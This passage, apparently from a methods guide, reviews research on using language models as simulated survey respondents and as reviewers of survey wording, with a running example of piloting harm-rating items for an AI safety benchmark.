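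Shor and colleagues compared the answers of about thirty models with those of more than 17,000 participants in a 2021 survey on 30 policy questions. For nearly every model, the typical error was largest for Republicans. With Claude 3 Haiku, it was about 12 points for Democrats and 24 for Republicans. They also argue that simulations are particularly inaccurate for rare groups, which is a problem because hard-to-reach groups are one of the main reasons people give for using simulations. Their GPT-3.5 results are more mixed. The average error for the 121 Black Republicans was 27 points, slightly less than the 30 for all Republicans, but the simulated majority matched the real one on only half of the issues for Black Republicans, compared with 80% for all Republicans.

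Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, reports much the same weaknesses in Pew's *Q&A* on the future of polling. AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. Pew experiments with silicon sampling but doesn't use it for its published results. Kennedy objects partly on principle, because polls exist to give people a voice. The same objection would apply to a safety benchmark whose makers claim to measure models against the public's idea of harm.

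Nationality raises a similar problem. Wang used two small open models to simulate people in 30 European countries answering 42 survey questions. When the prompts gave only gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages had essentially no correlation with the real ones (a median of −0.03 across the questions). Naming the country raised the median to 0.52, but adding more details about the person did not consistently improve it. The models apparently applied one assumption to everyone from a country. Averaging the real results of neighbouring countries, without a language model, estimated each country's answers more accurately.

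Wang also found that the models ranked countries backwards on some questions where they took a high number to mean the opposite of what it did. Describing each end of the scale in words, as the nurse prompt in the previous section does, fixed this.

### Links between questions

Test makers look at which answers correlate to decide whether a set of items measures one thing or several. If people who judge dangerous medical advice harshly are no harsher than anyone else about insults, a single "harm" score may combine two separate standards.

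Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of answers that captures the largest share of the variation between respondents. When that share is high, a respondent's score on this one scale is a good guide to all their opinions. The share was substantially higher among simulated respondents than among people, and the secondary patterns in human opinion were missing. A simulated pilot could therefore make 30 items appear to measure one thing when human ratings would reveal two or three.

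Simulated answers can also match people's in the average strength of the associations between answers while getting the individual associations wrong. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 stand in for 9,249 participants in a 2012 American survey about 17 music genres. They measured the association between liking one genre and liking another with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Across the 136 pairs of genres, it averaged 0.26 for people and 0.25 for the three models' simulated respondents combined.

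But these links were largely different, with a correlation of only 0.06 between the human and simulated associations. People who liked blues also tended to like bluegrass (0.44), but this link was much weaker in the simulation (0.16). Liking hip-hop was almost unrelated to liking bluegrass among people (0.07) but strongly related in the simulation (0.61). The simulated averages were also inaccurate. About 26% of people liked gospel or other religious music, compared with 76% to 89% of simulated respondents, depending on the model.

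### Whole respondents

A simulated sample could have the right percentages on every question and still contain no respondent who resembles a real person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) introduced the respondent coverage gap to test for this.

They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point, with the distance between two people being the average difference between their answers. For each real person, they find the nearest simulated respondent and record the distance. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which is the value that 95% of people fall below. Finally, they divide it by the same quantity for the distance from each person to the nearest other person:

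RCG = d₉₅(person → nearest simulated respondent) / d₉₅(person → nearest other person)

If 95% of people have another person within 0.30 of them, but the distance must increase to 0.36 for 95% to have a simulated respondent that close, the gap is 0.36 / 0.30 = 1.2. A fresh sample of people should score about 1, and Kumagae and Kaneko found that it did.

The test used American participants in two surveys and compared six language models with some purely statistical methods. The simplest of these takes the human percentages for each question and draws every answer independently, so it can easily create a simulated person who attends church every week and doesn't believe in God. A Gaussian copula uses the same percentages but also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions.

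| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Independent draws beat all six models, but they had a large advantage because their percentages came from the same people they were tested on. The models had to work from demographic facts and a few of the simulated person's earlier answers. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match the human percentages on each question, the models' gap on the World Values Survey fell to between 1.13 and 1.15, slightly better than independent draws. So the models lost to this baseline because they had the percentages wrong. The way they combined answers did contain some useful information, though less than the copula got from correlations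 alone.

Llama-3.3-70B produced respondents close to typical people but none close to unusual ones. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano produced some combinations of answers that were far from any real person's. Two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well as independent draws on that survey, but no model or setting beat the copula. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a separate study, by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, in which a copula matched the best language models.

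A copula is not an easy substitute for a human pilot, because it needs human answers to the items before it can generate any. A team that wants only the average rating of each pair can ignore the coverage gap. The gap matters if the team wants to know how many raters are strict about medical advice but relaxed about insults, or wants a realistic panel of simulated raters to reuse on later items.

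### Individual people

The usual measure for individual prediction is accuracy, the share of a person's answers that the model gets right. Accuracy means little without a baseline, because if 90% of people give the same answer to a question, a model can be 90% accurate by giving that answer for everyone.

*Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) reports some of the best published results, from simulating the 1,482 participants in a national face-to-face survey in Chile. On trust in political parties, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick were each correct for 94% of participants. They also had identical scores for precision (0.883) and for F1 (0.911), which combines precision with the share of each answer that the model finds. A model would get these scores if it gave everyone the same answer and 94% of people agreed with it. Its precision, for instance,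 would be 0.94 × 0.94. All three models therefore almost certainly gave the same answer for every participant.

That is still useful for a pilot, because the models correctly identified a question on which nearly everybody agrees. Test makers often want to drop such questions because they reveal little about how people differ. But there is no sign that the models could tell who the other 6% were. Opinion was more divided on the state of the national economy, and there GPT-4o-mini was right for only 53% to 55% of people.

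Shor and colleagues compare models with a baseline of always guessing the majority answer. Their measure, the proportionate reduction in error, is (E₁ − E₂) / E₁, where E₁ is the number of mistakes from the baseline and E₂ is the number the model makes. Claude 3 Haiku did best, with 72% of its answers correct and a reduction of 0.35. For every 100 answers, it made 28 mistakes, compared with about 43 from guessing the majority.

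Ku and colleagues ran a harder test, which they call cross-survey transfer. They gave language models a Taiwanese voter's answers to 28 questions and had the models predict that voter's answers to 14 others.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 46.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest, trained on about 960 people from the survey | 58.3% |

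The best language model therefore achieved nearly half of the random forest's improvement over always guessing the most common answer, without any training on the survey. That is respectable, though 5.5 points is a small improvement. Average accuracy ranged from 67% on which party would best improve welfare to 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification. The independence question had an 11-point scale, which makes an exact match harder, but the random forest still reached 56% on it.

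*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) reports the most favourable result. GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. However, a model can do this without any information about the individual, by picking the more popular story. If 70% of people prefer one story, a model that picks it will agree with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). So the result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can identify the more popular option, which is much of what a team needs for ranking drafts, but not that it can predict who will disagree.

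### Why the answers go wrong

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one probably applies. One is memorization, in which a model reproduces published results from its training data instead of predicting them. This would explain why Verasight's system did so well on presidential approval, a question with thousands of published polls. But approval is also unusually easy to predict from a person's party, and Shor and colleagues note that memorization and real inference are hard to tell apart. Questions about events after a model's training data ended are a cleaner test. Memorization can't explain GPT-3's success at predicting votes in the 2020 election, for example, though the personas in that test included each person's party.

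Draft items have no published ratings for a model to memorize, so in a simulated pilot the model must predict people's answers without recalling them. For the same reason, a team can't rely on accuracy figures from older items. If it checked its method on a well-known benchmark whose human ratings are online, the method might look much more accurate than it would be on the 60 new pairs.

Stereotyping is another possible cause. Shor and colleagues estimated how strongly each characteristic affected the real and simulated answers, and found that the models relied heavily on party and used the other characteristics much less accurately. Party does predict many political opinions, so relying on it can produce good averages. But it works badly for people who depart from their party's line, and it would also make simulated opinions correlate too strongly with one another, as Barrie and Cerina observed.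 Stereotyping can't be the whole explanation, because Verasight's simulated partisans were too moderate.

Simulated answers can also change with the order of the facts in a persona prompt. When Shor and colleagues shuffled that order 100 times for GPT-3.5, without changing the wording, simulated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

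Another explanation is the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. A base model learns to match frequencies, so if 60% of similar texts continue in one way, it does best by giving that continuation a probability of 60%. Chatbot training instead rewards the responses that people or automated judges prefer. The model then gets the most reward by always giving the response that 60% of judges prefer. This would turn a 60–40 split among people into near-unanimity among simulated respondents.

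Ku and colleagues tested a narrower version of this idea by altering the three models internally so that they no longer tended to refuse requests. If safety training narrows the answers, this change should have widened the spread. The spread rose slightly for gpt-oss, from 0.85 to 0.90 of the human standard deviation, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma3. The rest of the chatbot training remained in place and may still cause much of the narrowing. But a team that switched to a model without safety restrictions to get more realistic disagreement about harm could easily get less disagreement.

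## Finding faulty wording

Researchers use cognitive pretests to find reasons why people's answers might not mean what the researchers think they mean. Someone may misunderstand a term, or understand the question but not know the answer. Their answer may fit none of the options, or the question may take so much effort that they stop reading and pick something.

Interviewers look for these problems with follow-up questions called probes. *Cross-cultural translation and linguistic validation of the eating motivation survey*, which describes interviews with older Chinese adults, lists several, including what the person recalled when answering and whether any words made them uncomfortable. For *Overview of the limb injury measurement battery for quality of life (LIMB-QOL)*, researchers interviewed 41 people with limb injuries by telephone. They divided the draft items into sets of 40 to 80 and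 had at least five people go through each set. The team's 60 pairs would make one such set, although samples of five miss many problems.

A language model can act as a reviewer, reading a draft and listing its faults as a survey expert would. It can also act as a simulated respondent, answering the item, perhaps along with follow-up probes, while the researcher looks for odd answers. Only simulated respondents count as silicon sampling, but most of the evidence is about reviewers.

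### Models as reviewers

In an early trial, *ChatGPTest* (2024), Olivos and Liu proposed getting comments from GPT models before human pretesting, so that fewer rounds with people would be needed. They compared GPT-4's comments with an expert's published judgments on seven features that make questions hard to understand, such as rare words and complex syntax. GPT-4 was good at finding problems and suggesting improvements, but its suggestions didn't always match the expert's.

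Metheney and Yehle (2025), in *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, ran a larger test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked the models to list up to five features of each of 262 survey questions that could lead people to interpret it in different ways. They sorted the output into 11 kinds of fault, and Metheney assessed the same questions herself. Model and human agreed on whether a fault was present about 80% of the time. In about 15% of cases only the model flagged a fault, and in about 5% only the human did.

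The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds because it includes all the faults that neither Metheney nor the models flagged. The models raised an average of 2.69 of the 11 faults per question, or about 24%. If 15 of those 24 percentage points had no human counterpart, Metheney disagreed with roughly three in five of the models' flags. The output also mentioned vague wording for 98% of questions, partly because the researchers had defined vagueness too broadly. A team can't use a warning that applies to nearly every question to decide which ones to rewrite. Other false alarms came from missing context. For example, the models flagged a question for assuming that people had no passport, when an earlier question had already filtered out those who did.

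*Responsible AI to Advance Survey Design and Data Collection* (Yan, 2026) describes a test by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, that compared four newer AI setups with human reviewers. The setups were ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft's Copilot running GPT-4 Turbo, Copilot running GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They reviewed the same questions as two survey methodologists and a non-expert who used the Question Appraisal System (QAS), a checklist of common faults. The non-expert using the checklist found the most problems. Among the models, Claude found the most and GPT-5 the fewest. The methodologists listed fewer problems than most of the models.

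NORC judged more than 80% of the models' flags to be valid concerns, though not all of these needed fixing. The models were good at finding structural faults such as long lists and missing neutral options, but they overstated concerns about sensitivity, stigma and burden. They missed subtler comprehension problems, cultural framing and hidden assumptions, which are the faults researchers most need interviews to find. Yan recommends using models first to pick out questions for closer human review.

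A stricter comparison gave a less favourable result. In *Survey question evaluation at scale* (2026), Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues had GPT-4 apply the full checklist to 118 questions written by master's students. The checklist requires 27 yes-or-no decisions per question. The students had already assessed their own questions, and an expert with over 20 years' experience also assessed them.

| | GPT-4 | Students | Expert |
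|---|---|---|---|
| Problems flagged per question | 3.5 | 6.3 | 12.1 |
| Average share of the expert's flags also raised | 22% | 37% | – |
| Average share of own flags the expert did not raise | 25% | 31% | – |

GPT-4 did worse than even students checking their own questions. It was especially likely to overlook missing answer options, questions that asked two things at once, and wording that made one answer seem more respectable than the others. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed 30 of the questions. Among faults that bias answers, such as sensitive wording and difficult recall, it flagged 62% of those the expert had flagged, compared with 21% for GPT-4. Models have improved further since, so GPT-4's results are probably a poor guide to what a team would get today.

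NORC's models flagged sensitivity too often, while GPT-4 flagged it too rarely. This difference may come partly from the models and partly from the humans they were compared with. NORC's methodologists listed relatively few problems, while the expert in the other study used a checklist that encourages people to find many. Roberts and colleagues do not treat their expert's review as ground truth. When two more experts reviewed the 30 questions, the three experts' averages ranged from 7.3 to 11.3 problems per question. Pairs of experts agreed on about 72% of decisions, while the two models agreed on 83%, and the models' agreement was still higher after a correction for chance. A second model is therefore likely to add less to the first model's review than a second expert would.

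In *Can Generative AI Enhance Spanish Questionnaire Translation Review?*, a U.S. Census Bureau study, Goerman, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) found even more disagreement between GPT-5-mini and teams of bilingual reviewers. Human and model recommendations were identical in one case, a mistranslation of "LED lightbulbs". They partly agreed in 15 cases and differed in 44, and in 69 only one side made a recommendation. Giving the model a checklist barely changed its advice. The researchers have not yet assessed whose recommendations were better, so these counts show that the model was no substitute for the human reviewers, but not that its advice was wrong.

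Even a mediocre model reviewer can be worth using because it takes so little time. Roberts and colleagues' expert needed about 15 minutes per question, or 15 hours for 60 pairs, while GPT-4 needed less than a minute each. Faults that the model misses leave the team no worse off if it still interviews people afterwards, but they go into the benchmark if the model's review replaces the interviews.

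### Simulated interviews

Models can also imitate the interview. In *LLMs for survey pretesting*, Sturgis, Roberts and Robinson (2026) planted problems in 20 questions and added 7 questions from the European Social Survey as controls. They tried three prompts for simulated cognitive testing and a simpler prompt for simulated expert review. The best, a guided cognitive test, detected 75% of the planted problems with few false positives. Simulated testing and simulated review found different types of problem, as human testing and review do, so the researchers suggest using both. Checking a 20-item questionnaire took less than an hour and cost a few dollars.

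That is a good result, much better than in the human experiment mentioned earlier, where only a third of people noticed a missing answer option. But the test was small. If each question contained one planted problem, 75% means 15 out of 20, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%. With 7 controls, a single false alarm would be a rate of 14%. The results also depended on the setup. Structured prompts that worked well on openly available models did badly on the one proprietary model. The open models caught more faults but were much worse at telling flawed questions from sound ones. Researchers can also plant only faults they already know about, and interviews are most valuable for finding unexpected ones.

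Comparing simulated interviews with real ones avoids that limitation. *Integrating ChatGPT into the cognitive pretesting of questionnaires* (Lenzner and Hadler, 2025) does this with 10 items that the researchers' institute, GESIS in Germany, had already pretested on people. They asked ChatGPT-4o to find problems in the items, suggest probes, answer the probes as respondents would, and sort real people's answers into categories. In their preliminary results, ChatGPT's work often overlapped with the experts' on every task except answering the probes, where its answers "only marginally match" those of actual respondents. Ten items is a small number, but the contrast is informative because the same model did all four tasks on the same items.

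Simulated respondents may be more useful for finding technical faults. Researchers at NORC built a short web survey with four deliberate errors and asked Claude to take it as a mother of four. Claude reported all four errors, according to Yan: "Forks" had replaced "Yes" as an option, the survey allowed no more than three children, and two answers led to the wrong next page. The persona helped expose the limit on children, since a simulated mother of two could have answered that question without trouble. Even so, NORC judged the approach unfit for routine use and is moving to one that checks a web survey against its source document.

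### What a smooth run means

Claude would almost certainly notice if a form rejected its answer, but it can miss an ambiguous item because ambiguity doesn't stop anyone from answering. A fluent model can settle on one reading and give a sensible rating, with no sign that another reading existed.

Suppose 60% of people think the painkiller question is about the chatbot's reply and rate it 2, while 40% think it is about the user's request and rate it 4. The human ratings average 2.8, with a standard deviation of about 1. If every simulated respondent thinks the question is about the reply, they all answer 2. The team would see perfect agreement and conclude that the item was clear.

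Lenzner and Hadler's result is the most direct evidence that this danger is real. Metheney and Yehle found a related problem. They asked why people might *interpret* a question differently, but some of the output explained why people might *answer* it differently, for instance because they work in different industries. Distinguishing between the two is a large part of a cognitive interview's purpose. Simulated people may also be too competent to be confused. In *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, when it played people from poorer backgrounds than when it played richer ones, the reverse of the human pattern. Verasight's simulated respondents also almost never said "don't know" about zoning rules.

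Simulated respondents do sometimes make informative errors. Wang's models read the scale backwards on some questions, which could alert a team to a badly labelled scale. Sturgis and colleagues' guided test also suggests that a model can find many faults when the prompt makes it examine how it would understand and answer the question. Most silicon sampling only collects ratings, so the prompt doesn't call for this examination. Studies that compare only ratings also can't show whether simulated respondents can find faulty wording. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) explicitly separate cognitive pretesting from choosing among draft questions, and test only the choosing.

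A clean result is more reassuring if the method catches most faults. Suppose 20 of the 60 pairs have faulty wording, and the method wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If it catches 75% of the faulty pairs, it flags 15 of them and 4 sound ones. Of the 41 pairs that pass, 5 are still faulty, or about 12%, compared with 33% at the start. If it catches only 22%, about 52 pairs pass and roughly 16 of them are faulty, or 30%, so passing is almost no evidence that a pair is sound. The higher rate may be realistic for textbook faults, but there is no good estimate for misreadings that nobody anticipated.

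### A badly worded harm item

An early draft of the painkiller item might have shown the user's request and the chatbot's reply, followed by this question:

> How harmful and inappropriate is this for a vulnerable user? 1 = not at all, 2 = slightly, 3 = somewhat, 4 = quite, 5 = extremely

A reviewer model could flag at least five faults, all of which correspond to entries on the QAS checklist.

| Wording | Fault |
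|---|---|
| "harmful and inappropriate" | Asks two things at once, and a reply can be tasteless but harmless |
| "this" | Could mean the request or the reply |
| "a vulnerable user" | Could mean a child, a confused elderly person or someone who is suicidal |
| "somewhat" and "quite" | Close in meaning, so people may use them interchangeably |
| No "don't know" option | Forces people to guess if they don't know how many tablets are dangerous |

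A model might miss some flaws, because GPT-4 was weak at spotting double questions and missing options. But the team could run several prompts in a few minutes and check the combined list by hand. The revised question might read "How harmful is the chatbot's reply to the user who asked?" and have clearer labels and a "don't know" option.

Suppose an interviewer then tries the new version on three people. One imagines a parent whose toddler has got into the medicine cabinet, and rates the reply 1. Another imagines someone planning suicide, and rates it 5. The third takes the poison centre's phone number as a sign that the chatbot suspected something, and rates the reply 4 because it named a number of tablets anyway. All three understood every word, but their ratings differ because each imagined a different story about the user.

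A model asked for possible interpretations could have invented any of these stories, but it could also have invented thirty more, and the team can't rewrite an item to rule out everything a reader might imagine. The interviews show which stories human raters came up with on their own. Simulated respondents could still help with the next step by rating the reply once with the toddler specified and once with the suicidal user. A large gap between the ratings would suggest that the user's situation matters enough to state in the item, though it wouldn't show which situation people assume when the item leaves it out.

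## Ranking draft questions before fielding

Once the team has fixed the wording of its 60 pairs, it has to choose 30 of them. For this it mostly needs to know how the pairs rank, not their exact ratings. If simulated respondents rated every pair half a point too high, the averages would be wrong, but the team would still know which pairs people find most and least harmful.

Ranking items by their average answer shows which ones sit near the top or bottom of the scale, where nearly everyone answers alike and the item reveals little. Ranking by variance shows which items people disagree about, and ranking by the gap between two groups, such as parents and other adults, shows which items separate them. An item can do well on all of these and still fail to measure what it was meant to. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) proposes using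 simulated respondents to check this too, but notes that there has been little research on how well they do it.

### Working out a rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). For example, simulated respondents might rank six pairs from A (most harmful) to F (least harmful), while a human pilot produces a slightly different order.

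| Pair | Simulated rank | Human rank | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

When there are no ties, the formula for n items is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89.

That is high, but whether it leads to a mistake depends on how many pairs the team keeps. If the team keeps only the most harmful pair, it will keep A and wrongly drop B. If it keeps four, it will include D and wrongly drop E. It makes no mistake if it keeps two, three or five. Mixing up D and E hardly matters if people rate them 2.6 and 2.7 on average, because a human pilot with 25 raters could easily put them in the wrong order too.

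### The Baltimore experiment

Bafna and colleagues ran the most direct test of this use with the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of adults in Baltimore City and neighbouring Baltimore County. They built one simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 participants in 2025. For each one, they told GPT-4.1 that it was a Baltimore resident answering a local survey, and gave it that participant's profile and answers to 258 questions. They then listed the new questions for 2026 and asked for short answers without explanations.

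The main test used 22 of these questions, on subjects such as local businesses, travel, housing and plans to move. On July 8, 2026, before anyone had answered them, the researchers preregistered the simulated answers, the predicted figures, the statistical tests and the thresholds for success, so that they couldn't change these later. The survey then collected answers from 1,161 residents.

This design rules out memorization of the results, because the model can't have learned answers that nobody had given yet. Preregistration also prevents researchers from trying dozens of setups and reporting only the best one. Bafna and colleagues chose their model and prompt by trial on older questions, from the 2024 survey, where GPT-4.1 outperformed six other models. Its variance ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.52 on those questions, but only at 0.31 on the new ones. Chance could explain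 the drop, but a setup also tends to score higher on the questions used to choose it than on new ones.

Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model could have seen earlier results for them. Leaving those ten out raised the correlation for average answers from 0.71 to 0.80, so memory of old results doesn't explain the success.

The researchers found a different kind of leak in six extra questions about transport problems, which were identical to questions in the 2025 survey. The prompts included the participants' old answers, and the simulated respondents repeated them. Including these six questions would have raised the correlation for average answers to 0.86, and the researchers rightly excluded them from the main test. One of the 22 main questions, on whether people had opened their windows in the past day, had the same problem, but removing it changes none of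 the conclusions.

The researchers' code for the registered predictions mistakenly discarded valid simulated answers to four questions. They corrected this after registration, using the same stored answers and no human data from 2026. The correction seems reasonable and raises the correlation for average answers from 0.62 to 0.71, but 0.62 is the preregistered result.

### How well the rankings matched

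The table gives the corrected results. For each pair of groups, the researchers ranked the questions by the difference between the two groups' answers, in standard deviations.

| Questions ranked by | Simulated respondents | 95% interval | Most similar 2025 question | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.34 to 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Variance | 0.31 | −0.22 to 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
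| City vs. county | 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Black vs. White | 0.68 | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Full-time workers vs. unemployed | 0.57 | 0.23 to 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Conservative vs. liberal | 0.08 | −0.40 to 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The simulated respondents met the preregistered thresholds on everything except variance and political ideology. With the predictions as registered, the employment ranking also fails, at 0.43. The intervals are wide because there were only 22 questions. The interval for average answers runs from 0.34 to 0.90, so the simulation could be anything from a weak guide to an excellent one.

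The fourth column shows how well a researcher could do without a language model, by looking up the human answers to the 2025 question with the most similar wording. This ranked the average answers poorly (0.22), as did using the average of all the 2025 questions on the same topic (0.19). GPT-4.1 did much better on this, but both baselines are weak. The first matches questions by shared words, and it paired questions about how often people walk or drive with one about how often they attend religious services. A fairer comparison would match questions by meaning, as *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) does for two surveys on automated vehicles. Even the word-matching baseline, however, beat GPT-4.1 on variance and ideology.

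The last column is the split-half ceiling. The researchers randomly divided the human respondents into two halves 1,000 times, ranked the questions separately in each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. For average answers the halves agreed almost perfectly (0.98), so the gap between that ceiling and the model's 0.71 is the model's error, not noise in the human data. For employment the halves agreed only moderately (0.55), probably because just 51 unemployed people took part, and the model predicted the ranking in one half about as well (0.51) as the other half did.

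Comparing the model with the split-half correlation makes the employment result look better than it is. Both halves contain sampling error, but a prediction can in principle be free of it, so a very good prediction can beat the split-half figure. If r is the correlation between the halves, the reliability of the full sample is roughly 2r / (1 + r), and an error-free prediction would correlate with the full sample at the square root of that reliability. For employment, r is 0.55, so the reliability is 0.71 and the limit is about 0.84, well above the model's 0.57.

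The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.72 for ideology, so noise explains only part of the score of 0.08. Conservatives and liberals in Baltimore differed by an average of only 0.15 standard deviations on these questions, most of which concern everyday matters such as windows and shops. GPT-4.1 correctly predicted which side would give the higher answer on 52% of the questions, about the rate expected by chance.

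The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4.1, each on the answers of 100 earlier participants. Neither ranked the average answers better than the original model. Both ranked variance better than the original, at 0.44 and 0.43, but no better than the word-matching baseline. On ideology, the version trained on 2024 answers reached 0.54, while the one trained on 2025 answers reached only 0.11. Because these results are so unstable, a team would be unwise to rely on either version for political differences.

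### Which questions a researcher would have kept

Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether simulated rankings lead to better choices of questions, but their published predictions for each question allow a rough check.

If a researcher had used the simulated answers to discard the six questions whose averages were closest to either end of the scale, five of the six choices would have been correct: those on cycling, public transport, trouble getting to medical appointments, vacant lots and fear of deportation. The sixth, on where people would prefer to live in three years, would have been a bad mistake, because its simulated average was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its real average was about 0.50.

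Choosing by variance would have worked less well. The ten questions with the highest predicted variance include only six of the ten on which people's answers varied most. A random choice would have included four or five. The researcher would have wrongly dropped the other four, one about how often people walk and three about how they open their windows.

Assuming that both sets of averages roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.71 across the 60 pairs would mean that about 23 of the 30 pairs ranked highest by simulated respondents were also in the human top 30, so the team would wrongly drop about 7. It would wrongly drop about 12 at the low end of the Baltimore interval, about 4 at the high end, and about 15 if it chose at random.

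The 60 pairs may be harder to rank than the Baltimore questions because they are more alike. They all ask about harm on the same five-point scale, while the Baltimore questions covered different subjects in different formats. Among the seven Baltimore questions about neighbourhoods and moving, the correlation for average answers was only 0.43. Among the 12 with a five-point scale, the correlation for variance was 0.03, so the simulated answers were practically no help in identifying which questions people disagreed about.

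The correlation for variance rose from 0.31 to 0.66 when the researchers divided each question's variance by the maximum possible for its average. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the average is m, the variance can't exceed m(1 − m), which is 0.25 when the average is 0.5 but only 0.09 when it is 0.9. The higher correlation suggests that the model captured something about how much people disagree, given their average answer. But that calculation covered questions in several formats, so the result of 0.03 is probably a better guide for a set of pairs that all use the same scale.

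Choosing questions that separate groups is also harder than the main results suggest. Simulated answers can produce a high correlation if they correctly predict which group will answer higher on each question, even if they don't predict which gaps are large. When the researchers ignored direction and ranked the questions only by the size of the gap, the correlation for city and county fell from 0.88 to 0.48. For race and employment, it was close to zero. The simulated gap between full-time workers and unemployed people was more than one standard deviation on five questions. Among real people, only the gap in car use was that large. The simulated gap in how many neighbours people knew by name was 1.07, while the real gap was 0.03.

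Applying the results to safety items requires further assumptions. The study covers one metropolitan area and one model family, and survey experts had already written all 22 questions to a usable standard. Rougher drafts might be harder to rank. GPT-4.1 ranked questions about behaviour and experience better (0.85) than questions about attitudes and perceptions (0.63), and a harm rating is closer to an attitude. Each simulated respondent also drew on a real person's answers to 258 questions, most of them about life in the same area. A benchmark team is unlikely to find an existing survey with as many questions about chatbots or harm.

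### Wrong levels and excess knowledge

The predicted averages were often close to the real ones, with a median error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted distributions of answers were much less accurate, and differed significantly from those of real respondents on 20 of the 22 questions. About 85% of simulated respondents said they walked somewhere a few times a week, compared with 16% of real respondents, and three quarters wanted to stay in their current home, compared with 30%.

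These errors help reconcile the Baltimore study with a more negative one from Pew Research Center. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly. Their chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that simulated respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between groups. Both faults also appear in the Baltimore study, but a ranking of average answers can still be accurate despite them.

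Rankings from simulated respondents become unreliable when the simulated respondents know things that people don't. The Baltimore survey asked residents which of 11 neighbourhoods they would seriously consider living in, which they would never consider, and which they knew nothing about. When GPT-4.1 ranked the neighbourhoods by how many people would consider living in them, its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one. When it ranked them by how many people knew nothing about them, the correlation was −0.36, so it tended to get the order backwards. For example, it predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, when the real figure was 56%. According to Bafna and colleagues, Pew found that simulated respondents also knew too much on factual questions.

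Telling a model that its persona is ignorant of something doesn't fully stop the model from using what it knows. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired obscure but real items, such as the food supplement psyllium husk, with invented ones that had similar-sounding names, such as "Psyllyer humb". They told personas that they had never heard of the item and had them rate it on a seven-point scale. If the models had set their knowledge aside, the real and invented items should have received similar ratings. But across five models from OpenAI and Google, personas rated real items with a good record an average of 0.32 points higher than the invented ones, and rated household chemicals with known hazards 0.57 points lower.

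When Lee and colleagues asked such personas whether they knew a real item, none claimed to, so a team can't check for this problem by asking simulated respondents what they know. The experiment had no human comparison, and real names may contain clues that invented ones lack, so the gap may not come entirely from stored knowledge.

The painkiller pair could easily have this problem. A person who doesn't know how many tablets are dangerous might judge the reply by its tone, or by whether it includes the poison centre's number. A simulated respondent might instead judge it by the actual toxicology, even if the prompt describes someone with no medical knowledge. The simulated ranking would then partly reflect how dangerous the replies are rather than how dangerous they seem to the public. That would mislead a team that wants the public's judgment, though it might suit one that wants a pharmacist's.

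### A pilot test of hurricane questions

*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, 2026) also tested language models as a replacement for a pilot, but measured success differently. It used a survey of 946 Florida residents about their preparations for Hurricane Milton in 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted how 189 of them had answered 16 questions about their daily schedules and hurricane preparations, based on background facts such as age, income, housing and previous experience of hurricanes.

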